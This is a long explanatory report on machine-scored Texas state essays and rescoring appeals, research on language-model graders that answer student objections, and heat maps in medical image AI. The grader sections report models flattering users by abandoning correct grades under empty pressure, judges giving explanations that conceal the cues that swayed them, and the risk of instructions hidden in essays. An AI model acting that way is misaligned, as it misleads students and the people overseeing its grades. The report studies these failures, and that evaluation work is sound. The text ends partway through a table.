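The district has to decide what to contest with little information. Since spring 2026, staff have been able to download what their students wrote, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Texas Assessment Program Updates 2025–2026* (2025). They can compare an essay with the public scoring guide, but nobody tells them why this essay got this score. After the first machine-graded tests, the agency offered to show districts the essays that had received zeros. The Texas Education Agency's *December 2023 STAAR Extended Constructed Responses* (2024) ruled out any questions about scoring at these viewings, for reasons of test security. A school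 in Texas can therefore contest a score without being able to ask about it. (Researchers have begun to build graders that answer a student's objection.)

Dallas sent in 5,420 tests for rescoring in 2025, and 35% came back with higher scores. At $50 for each test whose score did not rise, the district would have owed about $176,000, or $93 for every score that rose. Of the 59 tests from Thomas Jefferson High School, 22 came back with higher scores, and seven students went from failing to passing. One kept a place in a basketball class, and others avoided remedial English. The principal, Ben Jones, told the newspaper that parents at his school, most of whom have low incomes, were unlikely to risk $50 on a rescore themselves.

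Menchaca counts 2,758 review requests for reading tests in spring 2024, 21,620 in 2025 and 64,489 in 2026. Dallas says it alone asked for reviews of more than 4,600 answers in 2024, so the district and the state must have counted differently that year. Allison Matney of the Texas Center for School Accountability attributes the growth to press coverage and to superintendents talking to each other.

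### Why the share that rose is not an error rate

In 2025, about 28% of the 21,600 tests that Texas districts sent in for rescoring came back with higher scores. Districts choose which tests to send, and they choose in different ways, so 28% is not the engine's error rate for all essays. The 2026 figures for the San Antonio area come from KSAT's *Requests to rescore STAAR tests triple statewide* (2026), and those for Dallas come from KSAT's *STAAR rescoring requests triple after more Texas schools question computer grading* (2026).

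| District | Year | Tests sent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | 2025 | 5,420 | 35% rose |
| Alpine | 2025 | 79 | About 37% rose |
| Dallas | 2026 | More than 5,100 | 34% rose |
| Schertz-Cibolo-Universal City | 2026 | 597 | 24% rose |
| Northside | 2026 | 60 | 3 reached a higher performance level |
| Somerset | 2026 | 4 | 3 rose |
| North East | 2026 | None | – |

Somerset's 75% and Dallas's 34% come from the same scoring system in the same year. Northside used its own statistical model to choose which school's tests to send, and North East reviewed its students' scores and decided that appeals would not help. The percentages reflect how well each district picked its cases, and perhaps how much it was willing to spend.

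The choice of which tests to send in is only part of the explanation. Even if a district sent in tests at random, some scores would rise, because two careful readers often disagree and, under the rules, only disagreements that help the student count.

The fourth-grade question worth two points shows how this works. When two people scored it, they agreed on 67.9% of answers, and their average scores were practically the same. Suppose a district sends in 1,000 answers at random. If disagreements split evenly between higher and lower scores, the results would look like this:

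| Who gave the original score | New reader agrees | New reader would go higher | New reader would go lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person | 679 | About 160 | About 160 |
| The engine | 724 | About 138 | About 138 |

The district would hear only about the answers in the third column. It would see 16% of the human scores rise, even though nobody had made an identifiable mistake and no machine had been involved. It would see 14% of the engine's scores rise. The engine would look slightly better than the people because it agrees with a new reader more often.

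Essays have more possible scores, so they produce more disagreement. On the fourth-grade essay, the engine's combined mark for ideas differed from the human readers' mark 50.7% of the time and was 0.12 points higher on average. Allowing for that difference, if every essay had a second reading like the original human scoring, about 20% of the marks for ideas would rise and about 30% would fall. A district that sent in all its fourth-grade essays without reading them could expect about one ideas mark in five to rise, so a rate of 28% among essays that teachers picked out because the scores seemed too low is not very surprising.

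The 2026 results also support this. The state raised more than 13,300 scores, and people had given 42% of the original scores, according to Menchaca. People score only about a quarter of the answers, so a human score was about twice as likely to be raised as an engine score. This doesn't show that the engine grades better, because low-confidence routing gives people many of the hardest answers. But it does rule out machine grading as the main reason scores are raised.

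Ordinary disagreement is a poor explanation for the third-grade results in 2025, though. Dallas submitted about 450 third-grade tests for rescoring, and 85% came back higher. In nearly 40% of cases, the score rose by four or more points out of 10. Statewide, scores rose on about 70% of the third-grade tests that districts submitted. In the 2024 sample, the engine and the readers had differed by two or more points on only about 7% of third-grade essays for each mark. A district could reach a high rate by picking the most glaring cases, but it is hard to believe that districts across Texas picked so much better in third grade than in other grades.

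"What happened in third grade?" asked Stephanie Elizalde, the superintendent in Dallas. The answer isn't in the public record. The engine or the human readers may have been too strict on that essay, or someone may have set a rule wrongly. The 2024 figures can't show which, because the 2025 essay had a different question and therefore a different model. The Texas Education Agency lists no report on the engine more recent than spring 2024.

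### What the court decided

In August 2024, 33 school districts sued the agency to stop it from publishing that year's school ratings (Community Impact, *TEA to release 2024 and 2025 A-F ratings in mid-August*, 2025). Their complaints included short notice of changes to the rating system and the use of computers to score writing. A lower court blocked the ratings for almost a year.

The districts lost on 3 July 2025, when the Fifteenth Court of Appeals overturned that order in *Morath v. Pecos-Barstow-Toyah Independent School District* (2025). The court rejected the argument that the redesigned test was not "valid and reliable", according to ABC13's *State appeals court rules TEA can release 2024 A-F ratings*. Chief Justice Scott Brister wrote that courts could decide only whether the rating system is legal, "not whether it is wise or fair". The case concerned the powers of the state's education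 commissioner, not a student's right to an explanation or a human decision, which some other laws address.

The districts had pointed to the many scores that rose after a person read the answers again. Brister replied that a second reading shows whether the engine and a person agree, but "not necessarily which one was 'right'". This is correct for a single essay, but many second readings could still show whether the engine grades more harshly than people do, provided someone chose the essays at random and also counted the scores that would have fallen.

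Cambium's random check comes close to such a test. In spring 2024 the engine's average mark for ideas was higher than the human readers' on seven of the eight essays, and its average for conventions was higher on four and lower on four. A harsh engine would not produce that pattern, which supports the testimony of Andrew Ho, a Harvard professor who advises Texas on its tests. He said that the scoring system was not to blame for the many zeros on essay questions and that students' writing had got worse. However, the figures come from after the December 2023 round, when the zeros first caused alarm, and the check leaves out automatic zeros.

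The districts were not persuaded. Elizalde said one bad year might be an outlier, but she considered two a pattern. As the worked example shows, however, ordinary disagreement would produce rises every year. Michelle Rinehart, the superintendent in Alpine, had a better argument. When she complained, an official told her that grading writing always involves some variability. She accepted this but objected that the state then puts the scores into a rating system that makes no allowance for it.

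Rinehart's point still holds after the ruling, and later figures support it. KSAT reports that Dallas estimates second readings in 2026 raised the ratings of five of its schools, one from D to C and four from C to B. If rereading some of the essays can change a school's rating, the rating is less certain than a single letter suggests. This uncertainty matters a great deal in Texas, where years of failing ratings can lead the state to replace a district's elected board.

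### Correcting everyone at once

An appeal in Texas helps only the students whose tests the district sends in. Another student with an equally good essay and the same low score keeps that score if their district doesn't send in the test.

Another Texas correction in 2026 did reach everyone, but it didn't involve the automated scoring engine. About 27,200 students got extra credit on reading questions that ask for a typed word, number or short phrase, which are a separate type from the short answers and essays. Texas Public Radio's *After rescoring STAAR exams, 11 Texas districts seeing A-F grades improve* (2026) quotes the agency as saying that the engine graded none of these questions. The agency explained that some responses don't fit the original scoring rules. Experts review these responses every year and may decide, for instance, to accept "ferst" for "first". Nobody has to appeal or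 pay. In 2026 the change affected 1.7% of more than 1.6 million tests and raised the ratings of nine schools and five districts.

According to NBC10 Boston, a third-grade teacher in Lowell, Massachusetts, was reading her students' machine-graded essays from the state test in the summer of 2025 when she noticed scores that didn't make sense. Her district reported the problem to the state. The state's testing contractor then found wrong scores on about 1,400 of roughly 750,000 essays, and the state had those essays rescored.

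That is about 0.2% of the essays, but it isn't comparable to the 28% in Texas. The Massachusetts figure counts only essays affected by one particular fault, not those that another reader would have graded a point higher or lower. Massachusetts must have many of those too.

A random check can easily miss a fault this small. If people had reread a random tenth of the essays, or 75,000, about 140 would have had the fault. At the rates of disagreement in the Texas report, those 140 would have been hard to notice among more than 30,000 ordinary disagreements over scores, and they would have lowered overall agreement by about 0.2 percentage points. A teacher who knows how her students write can spot a bizarre score without statistics. The teacher's query was valuable because someone with access to all the essays then looked for similar cases.

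### Does a successful appeal change the engine?

In Texas, rescored appeals almost certainly don't help train the engine, at least not directly. Cambium trains it for the last time a few days after the test closes, and districts can appeal only once they have the results, after the engine has finished scoring. The 2024 report lists only two sources of training material, the earlier trials and the random sample from the current test. State officials also stress that the engine doesn't learn from one answer to the next.

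A corrected model would also be of little use, because Texas usually publishes its essay questions after using them, and the next year's questions get new models. A lasting correction would have to improve how Cambium builds all its models, for example by teaching them to handle a style of writing that they tend to score too low.

Simply adding the successful appeals to the training material would be a bad idea. Teachers chose these essays because the scores looked too low, and the rules prevent any score from falling, so an engine that learned from them would probably become more generous without becoming more accurate. The appeals would be more useful as clues about where to check the engine's scoring. When rescoring raises the scores of 70% of the third-grade tests that districts submit, the state could draw a fresh random sample of third-grade essays, have people grade them, and record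 the scores that should fall as well as those that should rise.

In Massachusetts, the teacher's query led to corrections for about 1,400 students. The state blamed a temporary technical issue, which suggests that the contractor repaired something in the grading process rather than changing what the engine had learned about good writing. There is no public sign that the engine now scores essays differently.

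Since December 2025, Texas has automatically had a person reread a student's essay, at no charge, whenever the student's total score is within one point of the next performance level (Texas Education Agency, 2026). A state law, House Bill 8, requires automatic rereading of certain reading tests from the 2027–28 school year, but the agency chose to start early (Texas Education Agency, *Automatic ECR Rescoring for Students One Point from the Next Performance Level*). Districts then receive a comparison of the old and new scores, again without reasons (Texas Education Agency, *Additional STAAR Reports*).

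This automatic rereading removes the $50 risk for the students with the most to gain from one point. In Northside, it affected 23% of reading tests in grades 3 to 8. Somerset found that it had already covered most of the essays its schools wanted to contest. But the rule gives another reading only to students one point below the line, so a student who has just cleared it keeps his score even if the engine graded his essay too generously. According to KSAT, officials from some districts said that the free rereadings left them money to contest more tests, and one said that the district had chosen students who were two points short.

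The engine was still in use in spring 2026, when students took more than 3.2 million reading tests. Under House Bill 8, three shorter tests a year are due to replace STAAR from 2027–28.

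## Essay graders that answer a student's objection

When a Texas school pays for a second reading of an essay, it gets a new score but no reasons. With a grader built on a language model, a student can say what he thinks is wrong with the score, and the grader can reply and change it. This is only useful if the grader can tell good objections from bad ones, which ordinary language models do poorly.

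*My Grade is Wrong!* (Hong, Cai and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a student has written an essay about whether to control use of the internet. The rubric, or list of grading criteria, runs from Level 0 to Level 2, and a language model puts the essay at Level 1 because it gives one argument on each side. The student replies that the rubric is wrong, that his arguments are very strong, and that he must therefore get Level 2. He points to nothing in the essay that the model overlooked. The model immediately raises the grade to Level 2, now citing the balance between the two sides as its reason.

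### Settling the argument by rule

Hong and colleagues built a system, CAELF, that is designed to be less easily swayed by a student's objections. Two copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, act as teaching assistants. One has instructions to lean towards praise and the other towards criticism. Each assesses the essay, and then they respond to each other for two rounds. In their example, assistants called Mike and Sarah start with opposite views, and Mike persuades Sarah.

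A third copy acts as the teacher. It turns the discussion into a list of separate arguments and notes which ones attack which. An ordinary program then decides which arguments stand, using a theory that the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung published in 1995. The theory ignores what the arguments say and looks only at the attacks. It searches for a "complete" set of arguments, which has to meet three conditions:

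- No argument in the set attacks another argument in the set.
- If an outside argument attacks a member, some member attacks it back.
- The set includes every argument that it defends in this way.

If there is more than one complete set, CAELF takes the largest. The language model uses the arguments in that set to write the grade and the feedback. When the student objects, the assistants discuss the objection, the new arguments are added to the old ones, and the program works out again which arguments stand.

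Two invented arguments about the internet essay show how this might work. Argument A is that the essay deserves Level 2 because it covers both sides. Argument B attacks A on the grounds that the essay mentions the other side only in passing and so lacks the depth that Level 2 requires. Nothing attacks B, so B is accepted, A is rejected and the grade is Level 1.

The student objects that his arguments are strong. This objection, C, attacks B. One of the assistants answers with D, that strong arguments for one side add no depth on the other. Nothing attacks D, so C is rejected and B is accepted again. The complete set is {B, D}, and the grade stays at Level 1.

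Suppose the student had instead pointed to his third paragraph, which explains when internet controls would harm honest users. If neither assistant can answer this new C, it defeats B. B was A's only attacker, so the complete set is then {A, C} and the grade rises to Level 2.

The student can see which argument defeated his, and repeating his more forcefully does not change the result. But the program works only with the arguments and attacks that the language models supply. If no assistant produces D, the empty objection succeeds. An assistant can also defeat the good objection by answering it with a false claim about the third paragraph. Taking the largest set can favour the side that produced more arguments, whatever their quality.

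### A test without students

Hong and colleagues tested CAELF on 500 argumentative essays. Four experienced coders, working in pairs, agreed on the correct level for each essay on four criteria: how well it states the issue, uses evidence, takes a position and reaches a conclusion. A separate copy of ChatGPT played the student, and no real students took part. It was told to refute each grade whether or not the grade was correct, and each grader faced one objection per grade. The figures below are averages over the four criteria.

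| Grader | Correct before objection | Correct after objection | Correct grades kept | Wrong grades corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAELF | 67.6% | 64.8% | 84.0% | 42.7% |
| GPT-4o | 70.5% | 46.7% | 46.9% | 27.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 63.6% | 36.1% | 26.6% | 28.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.0% | 36.4% | 22.5% | 33.4% |

After an objection, GPT-4o gave up 53% of its correct grades but corrected only 28% of its wrong ones. CAELF did much better on both measures. Since it runs on GPT-4o-mini, the weaker model, the improvement must come from its arrangement of assistants and rules.

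However, a grader that ignored every objection would have stayed at 67.6%, which is better than CAELF's 64.8%. The published figures are also inconsistent. If CAELF kept and corrected as many grades as the last two columns show, about 72% of its grades would have been correct after the objections, not 64.8%. On the "issue" criterion, the same calculation gives 68%, but the reported figure is 51%. CAELF does far better than the other graders on either set of figures, but it is unclear whether the objections improved its grades or made them worse.

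ChatGPT is also an odd substitute for a student. Real students mostly object when a grade seems too low, and some have noticed a real mistake. ChatGPT had to object to every grade without being told which ones were wrong, so it may often have argued for the wrong level. Real students might also try to cheat, and Hong and colleagues warn that a student could hide instructions to the language model in the essay.

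The four coders also rated samples of the written feedback out of 5. CAELF averaged 4.9 for readability and 4.3 for factual accuracy, but only 3.3 for helping students reflect on their own work. The ratings are the opinions of experienced markers, and the study did not measure whether students learned from the feedback.

### Giving way to pressure

Models have improved since 2024, and many now stand by their answers more often. Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, put 210 questions to 14 language models and then challenged the answers. The questions covered seven fields, including health, law and history, and asked for a fact, an explanation or advice. The challenges were of six types:

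| What the user attacks | Example |
|---|---|
| The truth of the answer | "That's completely false." |
| The evidence for it | "That's baseless." |
| The model's competence | "Your reasoning is flawed." |
| Its fit with accepted knowledge | "That contradicts standard interpretations." |
| The model's right to give advice | "You're not qualified to advise on this." |
| The harm it could do | "That advice could cause real harm." |

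Each challenge came in mild, medium and strong versions, and the models gave 32,340 replies in all. They kept their original claim in 65.0% of the replies, softened it in 18.4%, abandoned it in 15.1% and replaced it with another in 1.5%. About 96% of the original answers to the factual questions were correct, so nearly all the challenges to those answers were bad objections.

No type of challenge worked on every model. After a challenge to the truth of its answer, Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept its claim 22.8 percentage points more often than usual, while the small model DeepSeek 7B kept its claim 25.0 points less often. Newer and larger models were not consistently firmer, so a school can't assume paying for one will solve the problem.

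A model's wording is a poor guide to whether it has changed its position. The replies were accommodating towards the user in 85% of cases and openly resisted in only 2.3%. About a third contained an apology, but 59% of those kept the original claim unchanged. A student who reads "I apologise, you're right" may think his objection succeeded when his grade is the same as before.

GPT-5.2 was among the firmest models, abandoning its claim in only 0.8% of replies. The challenges followed templates and gave no actual argument, so the experiment can't distinguish a model that recognises empty objections from one that ignores all objections. Either would seem ideal when nearly all the objections are bad, but a student with a good point needs to know which one is grading the essay.

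Measured rates of yielding also vary a lot between studies. Alnasser and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Laban and colleagues in which models reversed about 46% of their answers when a user simply asked whether they were sure. Part of the variation comes from how researchers judge the replies. *FIGS* (2026) repeated an earlier test in which users dispute a model's answers in mathematics and medicine. GPT-4o judged that the model gave in to the user in 93 of 400 exchanges, while the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash put the number at 40 for the same replies. In some of the cases where the two judges disagreed, the model had kept its correct answer but phrased it differently from the answer key.

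Neither of these experiments involved grades, and a grade is probably easier to shift than a fact, because two sensible people can disagree about it. A language model's marking can also depend heavily on a few words in its instructions. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026) tested models on 570 students' computer science exams, each marked by two people. The best model's marks were off by 1.64 points out of 35 on average, while the two people differed by 2.61. But when the instructions began with a short passage telling the model to grade strictly, the marks of 14 of the 17 open models were off by 8 points or more, and three of those models stopped grading altogether. After five small models were trained further on about 3,900 graded examples, the passage had almost no effect on them. Similar training might also make a grader less sensitive to the tone of an objection, but the experiment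 did not test this.

### Reasons that did not produce the grade

A firm grader can still mislead a student about why he got his mark. If it says he lost a point for weak evidence, he will argue about the evidence. If the point depended on something else, he can win that argument and still not know how to improve.

One way to check a grader's explanation is to change the essay. The student in the opening section replaced two weak sentences with solid evidence, and his score stayed the same. Another way is to add a cue that should make no difference, such as a label giving the author's education, and see whether the score changes. If it does, the cue influenced the grader, and a faithful explanation would mention it.

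*The Silent Judge* (2025) asked two language models to pick the better of two answers and labelled the answers with cues such as "New". Both models favoured whichever answer was labelled "New", even when the labels were swapped. In their explanations, they seldom mentioned the label and usually praised the answer's content instead. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) found that such cues influenced every model it tested, especially cues about dates and education. Commercial models such as Claude and GPT-4o were as biased as the open ones but less likely to acknowledge it.

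*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Kumar, 2026) proposes a fuller test with five conditions that vary which labels the model sees and when. It measures whether the explanation, as well as the verdict, shifts towards the label. An explanation that changes while the text stays the same can't be based on the text alone. All of these tests can expose a hidden influence that someone thought to plant, but passing them doesn't prove that the stated reasons are the real ones.

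Research on essay grading has often stopped at easier checks than whether a machine's stated reasons affected its score. Hua, Jiao and Song (2025), in *Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters*, measured how similar the machine's reasons were to human raters' reasons. *Teach-to-Reason with Scoring* (2025) had GPT-4o compare the reasons from a small essay-scoring model with those from the larger model that had taught it. GPT-4o rated the small model's reasons at least as accurate in 66.7% of cases. Reasons counted as accurate if they contained only correct information, but a correct remark about an essay may have had no effect on its score.

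Huang, Wang and Hsieh (2026), in *Inside the Scorer*, looked for the effect inside the grader. They studied 25 open language models marking answers from a Taiwanese English test. They had another model rewrite 26 good answers into 104 versions, each spoiled in one respect, such as grammar, vocabulary or cohesion. Two trained raters checked all the versions and correctly named the spoiled criterion every time.

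For each criterion, such as grammar or vocabulary, the difference between a model's internal activations on the good answers and on the spoiled ones gives a "direction". Huang and colleagues added this direction to the model's activations while it marked a spoiled answer. If the model had a separate control for grammar, the grammar direction should have raised the score of an answer with spoiled grammar much more than the vocabulary direction did.

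Adding a criterion's own direction raised the score for five of the six criteria, usually by a fraction of a point. But on average it raised the score by less than 0.01 points more than adding another criterion's direction did, an advantage of about 2%. Even for the directions that Huang and colleagues could measure most reliably, the advantage was only about 8%. The criteria did have distinguishable directions on the longer answers, so a model can contain information about grammar without using it separately to decide the score. Probes of AlphaZero's network raised the same problem.

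A model that gives separate marks for grammar and vocabulary may be basing both on a single overall impression. Human markers do this too, and the models may have learned it from them. The findings may not apply to graders used in classrooms, because the models tested were fairly small, had no training in following instructions and agreed only modestly with human scores.

The opposite approach is to make the scoring simple enough to inspect. *ArguLens* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a grader that calculates the score from 31 measured features of an essay, such as average word length and the number of claims. A separate language model then writes feedback from the essay, the score and 14 of those features. The feedback can't include the measured values of the other 17, even if one of them lowered the score. But anyone with access to the program can change one feature and recalculate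 the score in a few thousandths of a second, which makes the stated reasons easy to test. On a large collection of American school essays, the grader's scores agreed with human scores at a kappa of 0.81, although people had labelled the claims and evidence by hand for that test. The grader also flags borderline scores and prompts the feedback model to recommend human review.

### The teacher who has to check

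That review may be less thorough than it sounds. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) had 12 experienced graders oversee an AI. They worked in four groups of three, with two groups from psychology and two from computer science. Each person received 82 answers from student tests, the points OpenAI's o4-mini had given each answer, and a model solution. They had 20 minutes, or less than 15 seconds per answer.

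Most participants started by grading everything themselves and comparing the results, but soon realised they could not finish. Many felt frustrated, bored or useless. They then looked for ways to choose what to check, such as answers with zero or full marks, or students who had just failed. One participant went through the answers with full marks to find undeserved points and felt bad about taking them away. Another looked for students whom the AI had wrongly failed, and enjoyed the work more. If most overseers feel the same way, they will find more of the AI's harsh mistakes than its generous ones.

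In a second session the groups designed their ideal screen on paper. All wanted ways to sort or group the answers, and several participants wanted to see how confident the AI was. Two groups left out the button for accepting or rejecting each answer, because it tempted them to regrade everything. Some wanted to discuss grades with the AI as they would with a colleague, and one group made it a penguin that dances when a student writes a good answer. Faas and colleagues note that a human-like AI may make its overseers more biased.

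The workshops collected experiences and ideas but did not measure how many of the AI's mistakes the graders caught. They also didn't include objections from students, which could help graders choose what to check. Fifteen seconds is too short to grade an answer from scratch, but it may be enough to check whether the AI overlooked a sentence the student pointed out.

Teachers can also review the AI's feedback before the student sees it. Lu, Ju and colleagues tested this in *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026), with 354 students and 11 teaching assistants in a University of Michigan economics course. For each grading criterion, their program, FeedbackWriter, uses GPT-4o to mark the relevant sentences in the essay, judge whether the student has met the criterion and draft a comment. The comment box stays empty until the teaching assistant inserts the draft, inserts a comment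 from previous years or writes a new one.

For each of two assignments, students wrote a draft, received comments and handed in a revision. Lu and colleagues randomly chose which assistants had the AI's suggestions for the first assignment, and the groups swapped for the second. The assistants without AI used a similar screen with the same criteria and the same past comments. The two groups marked 1,366 essays in total.

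| | With AI suggestions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of first drafts | 47% | 50% |
| Average score of revisions | 69% | 67% |
| Average score on a later quiz | 59% | 56% |

After adjusting for the quality of the first draft and other differences, Lu and colleagues estimated that the revisions gained 5 percentage points, or half a standard deviation (d = 0.50). That is a good result for a change in how people write comments. But GPT-4o also scored the drafts, using the same method that had produced the suggestions. Students who followed its advice were partly learning to write what GPT-4o scores highly, so a human marker may find a smaller gain. An expert who graded 60 of the essays by hand agreed with GPT-4o on 84.6% of the individual criteria, but 60 essays are too few to check the gain.

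The small difference on the quiz could easily be due to chance, so there is no good evidence that the AI's suggestions helped students learn more economics. The suggestions didn't save time either, although some assistants thought they did.

The assistants overrode 11.3% of the AI's judgements about whether an essay met a criterion. They made 4.7 overrides per first draft on the first assignment and 0.7 on the second, a drop that Lu and colleagues attribute to clearer criteria. The assistants said they formed their own judgement before looking at the AI's, and reread the essay when the two differed. One said that comments attached to particular sentences made it easier to reconstruct the reasons for a grade when a student asked for a regrade.

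### Yielding to good objections only

A grader needs a fixed standard to tell good objections from bad ones. *SoK* (2026), a survey of how people and machines grade law exams, concludes that task-specific criteria do more than anything else to bring a machine's grades close to human ones. It recommends checking each answer against criteria stated in advance. Clear criteria should help with objections too, because the grader can ask the student which criterion he has met and where. A reply such as "my third paragraph explains when controls do harm" answers that question and gives the grader something to check, unlike "my arguments are very strong."

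The grader's mark also has to depend on the criteria it cites. A developer could test this by correcting only the fault named in the feedback and checking whether the mark rises more than it does after an equally large improvement elsewhere in the essay. If the grader is still unsure after rereading the passage, it should pass the case to a teacher, with the criterion and the student's objection.

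Researchers could use pairs of essays to test whether a grader changes its grades for the right reasons. They would take an essay that experts place at Level 2, make a copy without the paragraph that earns it that level, and have experts confirm that the copy deserves only Level 1. The grader would see both versions with a grade of Level 1 and an identically worded objection, which says that the essay discusses the harm that controls can do. The objection is true only of the original, so the grader has to check the text to tell the two cases apart. A grader that gives in to pressure will raise both grades, while one that ignores objections will raise neither. Researchers could then vary the tone of the objection to see whether angry objections succeed more often than polite ones.

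Even a fairly good grader may do harm if too many students object without reason. Let f be the share of wrong grades that it corrects after an objection, and d the share of correct grades that it spoils. Objections make the grades more accurate overall only if the share of contested grades that are wrong is greater than

d / (d + f)

After objections, CAELF changed 16.0% of its correct grades to wrong ones and corrected 42.7% of its wrong ones. At those rates, objections improve its grades overall only if more than 0.160 / (0.160 + 0.427), or 27%, of them concern a real mistake. For GPT-4o the threshold is 66%. If these rates are right and hold for real students, CAELF would improve the grades in a class where at least three in ten objections concerned a real mistake, but would make them worse if only one in five did. The share could be that low if most of the original grades were right and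 many students objected just in case.

Real students might raise or lower the rates. They know their own essays, so their objections should be better than ChatGPT's. But they would also tell each other which phrases had worked, so a trial should include some students asked to try to win marks they don't deserve.

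## Heat maps in medical image recognition

A program that analyses X-rays may give a doctor only a diagnosis, such as probable pneumonia. Many developers add a heat map, a coloured overlay that marks the parts of the image that most influenced the result. In experiments so far, heat maps have done little to help doctors notice when the program is wrong, even though doctors can compare the marked area with what they see there themselves.

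### How a program draws a heat map

*Human-centered AI as a framework guiding the development of image-based diagnostic tools* found 26 papers on explainable programs for skin cancer. Seventeen of them used image-based explanations, and the most common method was Grad-CAM. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, designed it for convolutional networks, which pass an image through a series of layers. Each layer contains many filters, and each filter responds to one kind of pattern. A filter's output is a grid of numbers called a feature map, with high numbers wherever its pattern is strong. Grad-CAM usually takes the feature maps from the last convolutional layer, where filters respond to complex patterns such as parts of objects, and combines them in two steps:

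αₖ = (1/Z) · Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

H(i, j) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ · Aₖ(i, j))

Here y is the network's score for one diagnosis, such as pneumonia, and Aₖ(i, j) is the number in row i and column j of feature map k. The derivative ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j) is the rate at which the score changes with that number. Averaging it over all Z squares of the grid gives αₖ, the weight of feature map k for this diagnosis. The second formula multiplies each feature map by its weight, adds the results square by square, and replaces negative totals with zero, because those squares count against the diagnosis. The program then stretches the grid H over the image and colours the high values.

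Here is an invented example with two feature maps and a grid of four squares:

| Square | Feature map 1 (weight 0.5) | Feature map 2 (weight −0.4) | Weighted total | Heat map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper left | 0 | 3 | −1.2 | 0 |
| Upper right | 4 | 1 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Lower left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lower right | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The doctor would see a strong colour in the upper right and a faint one in the lower right, but not what pattern either filter responds to.

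The real grids are coarse too, measuring 14 by 14 squares in the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used. On an X-ray 35 cm wide, each square would be 2.5 cm across. A slower way to find the influential parts of an image is to cover one part at a time and measure how far the score falls. In an example with a cat and a dog, this gave very similar results to Grad-CAM but took far more computing.

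### A place without a reason

Suppose a heat map marks the lower left of a mole that a program has diagnosed as melanoma, a skin cancer. The dermatologist looks there, finds a feature typical of melanoma, and assumes that the program relied on it. But the program may have responded to something else in the same area, such as a surgeon's pen mark or a ruler. If she finds nothing there, she can't tell what the diagnosis is based on. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) calls this the interpretability gap and warns that it invites confirmation bias, because the doctor has to supply the reason herself.

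Heat maps can be more useful to developers than to doctors. *Model Science* (Biecek and Samek, 2025) describes a classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag common in horse photographs, and another that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Researchers found such faults by marking the influential parts of the images. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* reports that other researchers used heat maps, among other methods, to examine programs that detected COVID-19 in chest images.

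A developer can look at heat maps for hundreds of photographs and notice that the heat keeps falling on the corner with the tag. Chanda and colleagues checked their own program for diagnosing melanoma across 196 images. The heat was on average 35.9 times as strong inside the mole as outside it, compared with 4.1 times for an ordinary program. A doctor usually has only one map for one patient, which is too few to show a pattern. Even a large set of maps can't reveal that a program is relying on an irrelevant feature if that feature is in the right place, such as a pen mark on the mole.

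### Scrambling the network

A heat map can also look sensible without depending on anything the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested for this by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, from the output back towards the input. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that depends on that learning should change completely.

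Grad-CAM's maps changed when the network was scrambled, as did maps that plot the gradient, the effect on the score of a small change in each pixel. Guided backpropagation, which traces the score back to individual pixels and drops negative influences on the way, produced almost the same picture however much of the network was random. So did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the coarse Grad-CAM map by the guided backpropagation map. Selvaraju and colleagues had proposed this combination because it shows fine detail, such as the stripes that identify a tiger cat, and had found that it helped untrained people tell a stronger network from a weaker one. Both of those networks were trained, so the finding does not directly contradict the scrambling test, but it is hard to trust a map that looks almost the same when the network is random.

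Other methods were harder to classify. Some multiply the gradient by the image, and their maps still showed the outline of a bird after Adebayo and colleagues had scrambled several blocks of layers. The maps' values had changed a lot, since whether a pixel counted for or against the bird was now random, but someone looking at the map could easily have missed this.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels on the training images. The network memorised the wrong labels but could only guess on new images. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as though the digit's shape explained the answer. An edge detector, which traces outlines without a trained network, produced pictures much like some of the heat maps. A doctor therefore can't judge a map by how neatly it outlines the organ.

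*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) objected that the result of the scrambling test depends on the images used. When images contained two objects, only one of which determined the right answer, plain gradients and guided backpropagation both highlighted the correct object, and their maps looked different from those of a random network. Guided backpropagation may therefore be more useful than the original test suggested. The paper also pointed out that in general nobody knows what the correct map would be. A later review, *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), still concludes that the methods that failed the scrambling test cannot effectively help users understand a model.

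Scrambling has since become a routine check on new methods. *One Wave To Explain Them All* (2024) found that its maps resembled the originals less and less as it scrambled more layers. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), which presents a network built to be easier to interpret, also found little resemblance between its maps before and after scrambling. It takes this as a sign that the highlighted regions are the ones the model actually uses. That goes too far, since the test shows only that a map depends on the network, and such a map can still be wrong. People can also tamper with explanations. Biecek and Samek describe a case where small changes to a picture of a bird led a supposedly interpretable classifier to explain the picture by comparison with cars.

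### Clinicians and a biased model

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether heat maps help clinicians recognize when a model is faulty. In the study, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states reviewed cases of acute respiratory failure, including each patient's symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-ray. They then judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

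Each clinician saw two cases without AI, three with advice from a standard model and three with advice from a deliberately biased one. Jabbour and colleagues randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heat maps with the advice and 231 to see the advice alone. The accuracy figures below are the starting level of 73.0% plus the reported changes.

| Source of advice | Accuracy without heat maps | Accuracy with heat maps |
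|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
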